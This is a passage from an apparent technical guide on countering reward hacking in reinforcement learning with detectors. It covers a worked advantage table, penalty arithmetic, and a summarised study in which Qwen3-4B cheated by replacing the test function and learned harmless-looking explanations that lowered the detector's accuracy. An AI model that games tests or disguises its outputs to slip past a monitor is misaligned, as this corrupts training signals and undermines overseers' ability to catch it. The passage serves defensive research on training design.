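If a detector can recognise the unwanted text, the trainer can subtract reward from flagged responses or drop them from the update. Suppose the judge accepts three of eight answers. One is correct. The other two are wrong but include a second, solved problem, so the detector flags them. The table shows the advantages if a penalty of 2 lowers the flagged answers' reward from 1 to −1.

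| Answer | No intervention | Flagged answers dropped | Flagged answers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | +1.21 | +2.04 | +1.76 |
| Wrong, accepted and flagged (two answers) | +1.21 | No influence | −1.37 |
| Wrong, rejected (five answers) | −0.72 | −0.41 | +0.20 |

The penalty discourages the second problem, but it also gives ordinary wrong answers a positive advantage just because the detector didn't flag them. Dropping avoids this but doesn't discourage the second problem.

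Wong, Engels and Nanda compared the two methods in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which the policy could cheat by replacing the function that tested its code. Even when they used perfect labels to drop every successful hack, hacking emerged in four of ten runs. The labels did not count a response as a hack if it replaced the test function but also solved the problem. Such responses stayed in training and earned full reward, and replacing the function became more common. The same could happen if a trainer drops responses containing a second solved problem only when the answer is wrong, because correct answers with one would still earn reward. The detector should flag a second solved problem whether or not the answer is correct.

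Penalties failed in a different way, by encouraging the harmless-looking explanations mentioned earlier. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of hacks without a detector and in 29% with Qwen3-235B as the detector. In the three runs that the researchers examined, the detector's accuracy fell by 43% during training. The accuracy of three other judges not used in those runs fell by 30% to 34%, which suggests that they shared some of the detector's weaknesses.

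The size of the penalty matters too. A correct solution earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned 0.5. If a detector is right 90% of the time and deducts 3 points, a successful hack averages 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points, less than the 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 for an honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time. At 70% accuracy, the hack would average 1.4 and the honest attempt 0.65. In the experiments, small penalties did not stop the hacking. With a penalty of up to 6 points that grew with the detector's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless responses that the detector did not flag, such as a line of trivial code.

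Neither dropping flagged responses nor penalizing them is clearly better. When the detector was a probe, which reads the policy's internal activations, dropping kept the policy from learning to disguise those activations, though some hacking continued. When the detector was a language model, dropping had no advantage over a penalty. A stronger detector with a lower threshold for flagging responses helped more, and so did easier problems. Without a detector, hacking emerged in all runs on the hard problems but in only 60% of runs on the easy ones.

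It makes sense to penalise appended text only when it breaks a rule that code can check exactly, such as a ban on text after the answer field, because the policy can't change the result by rewording the text. If only a language model can recognise the text, dropping the flagged responses instead of penalising them at least avoids rewarding ordinary wrong answers for escaping detection. The trainer should keep a second detector out of training and use it only to check whether the policy is learning to evade the first.
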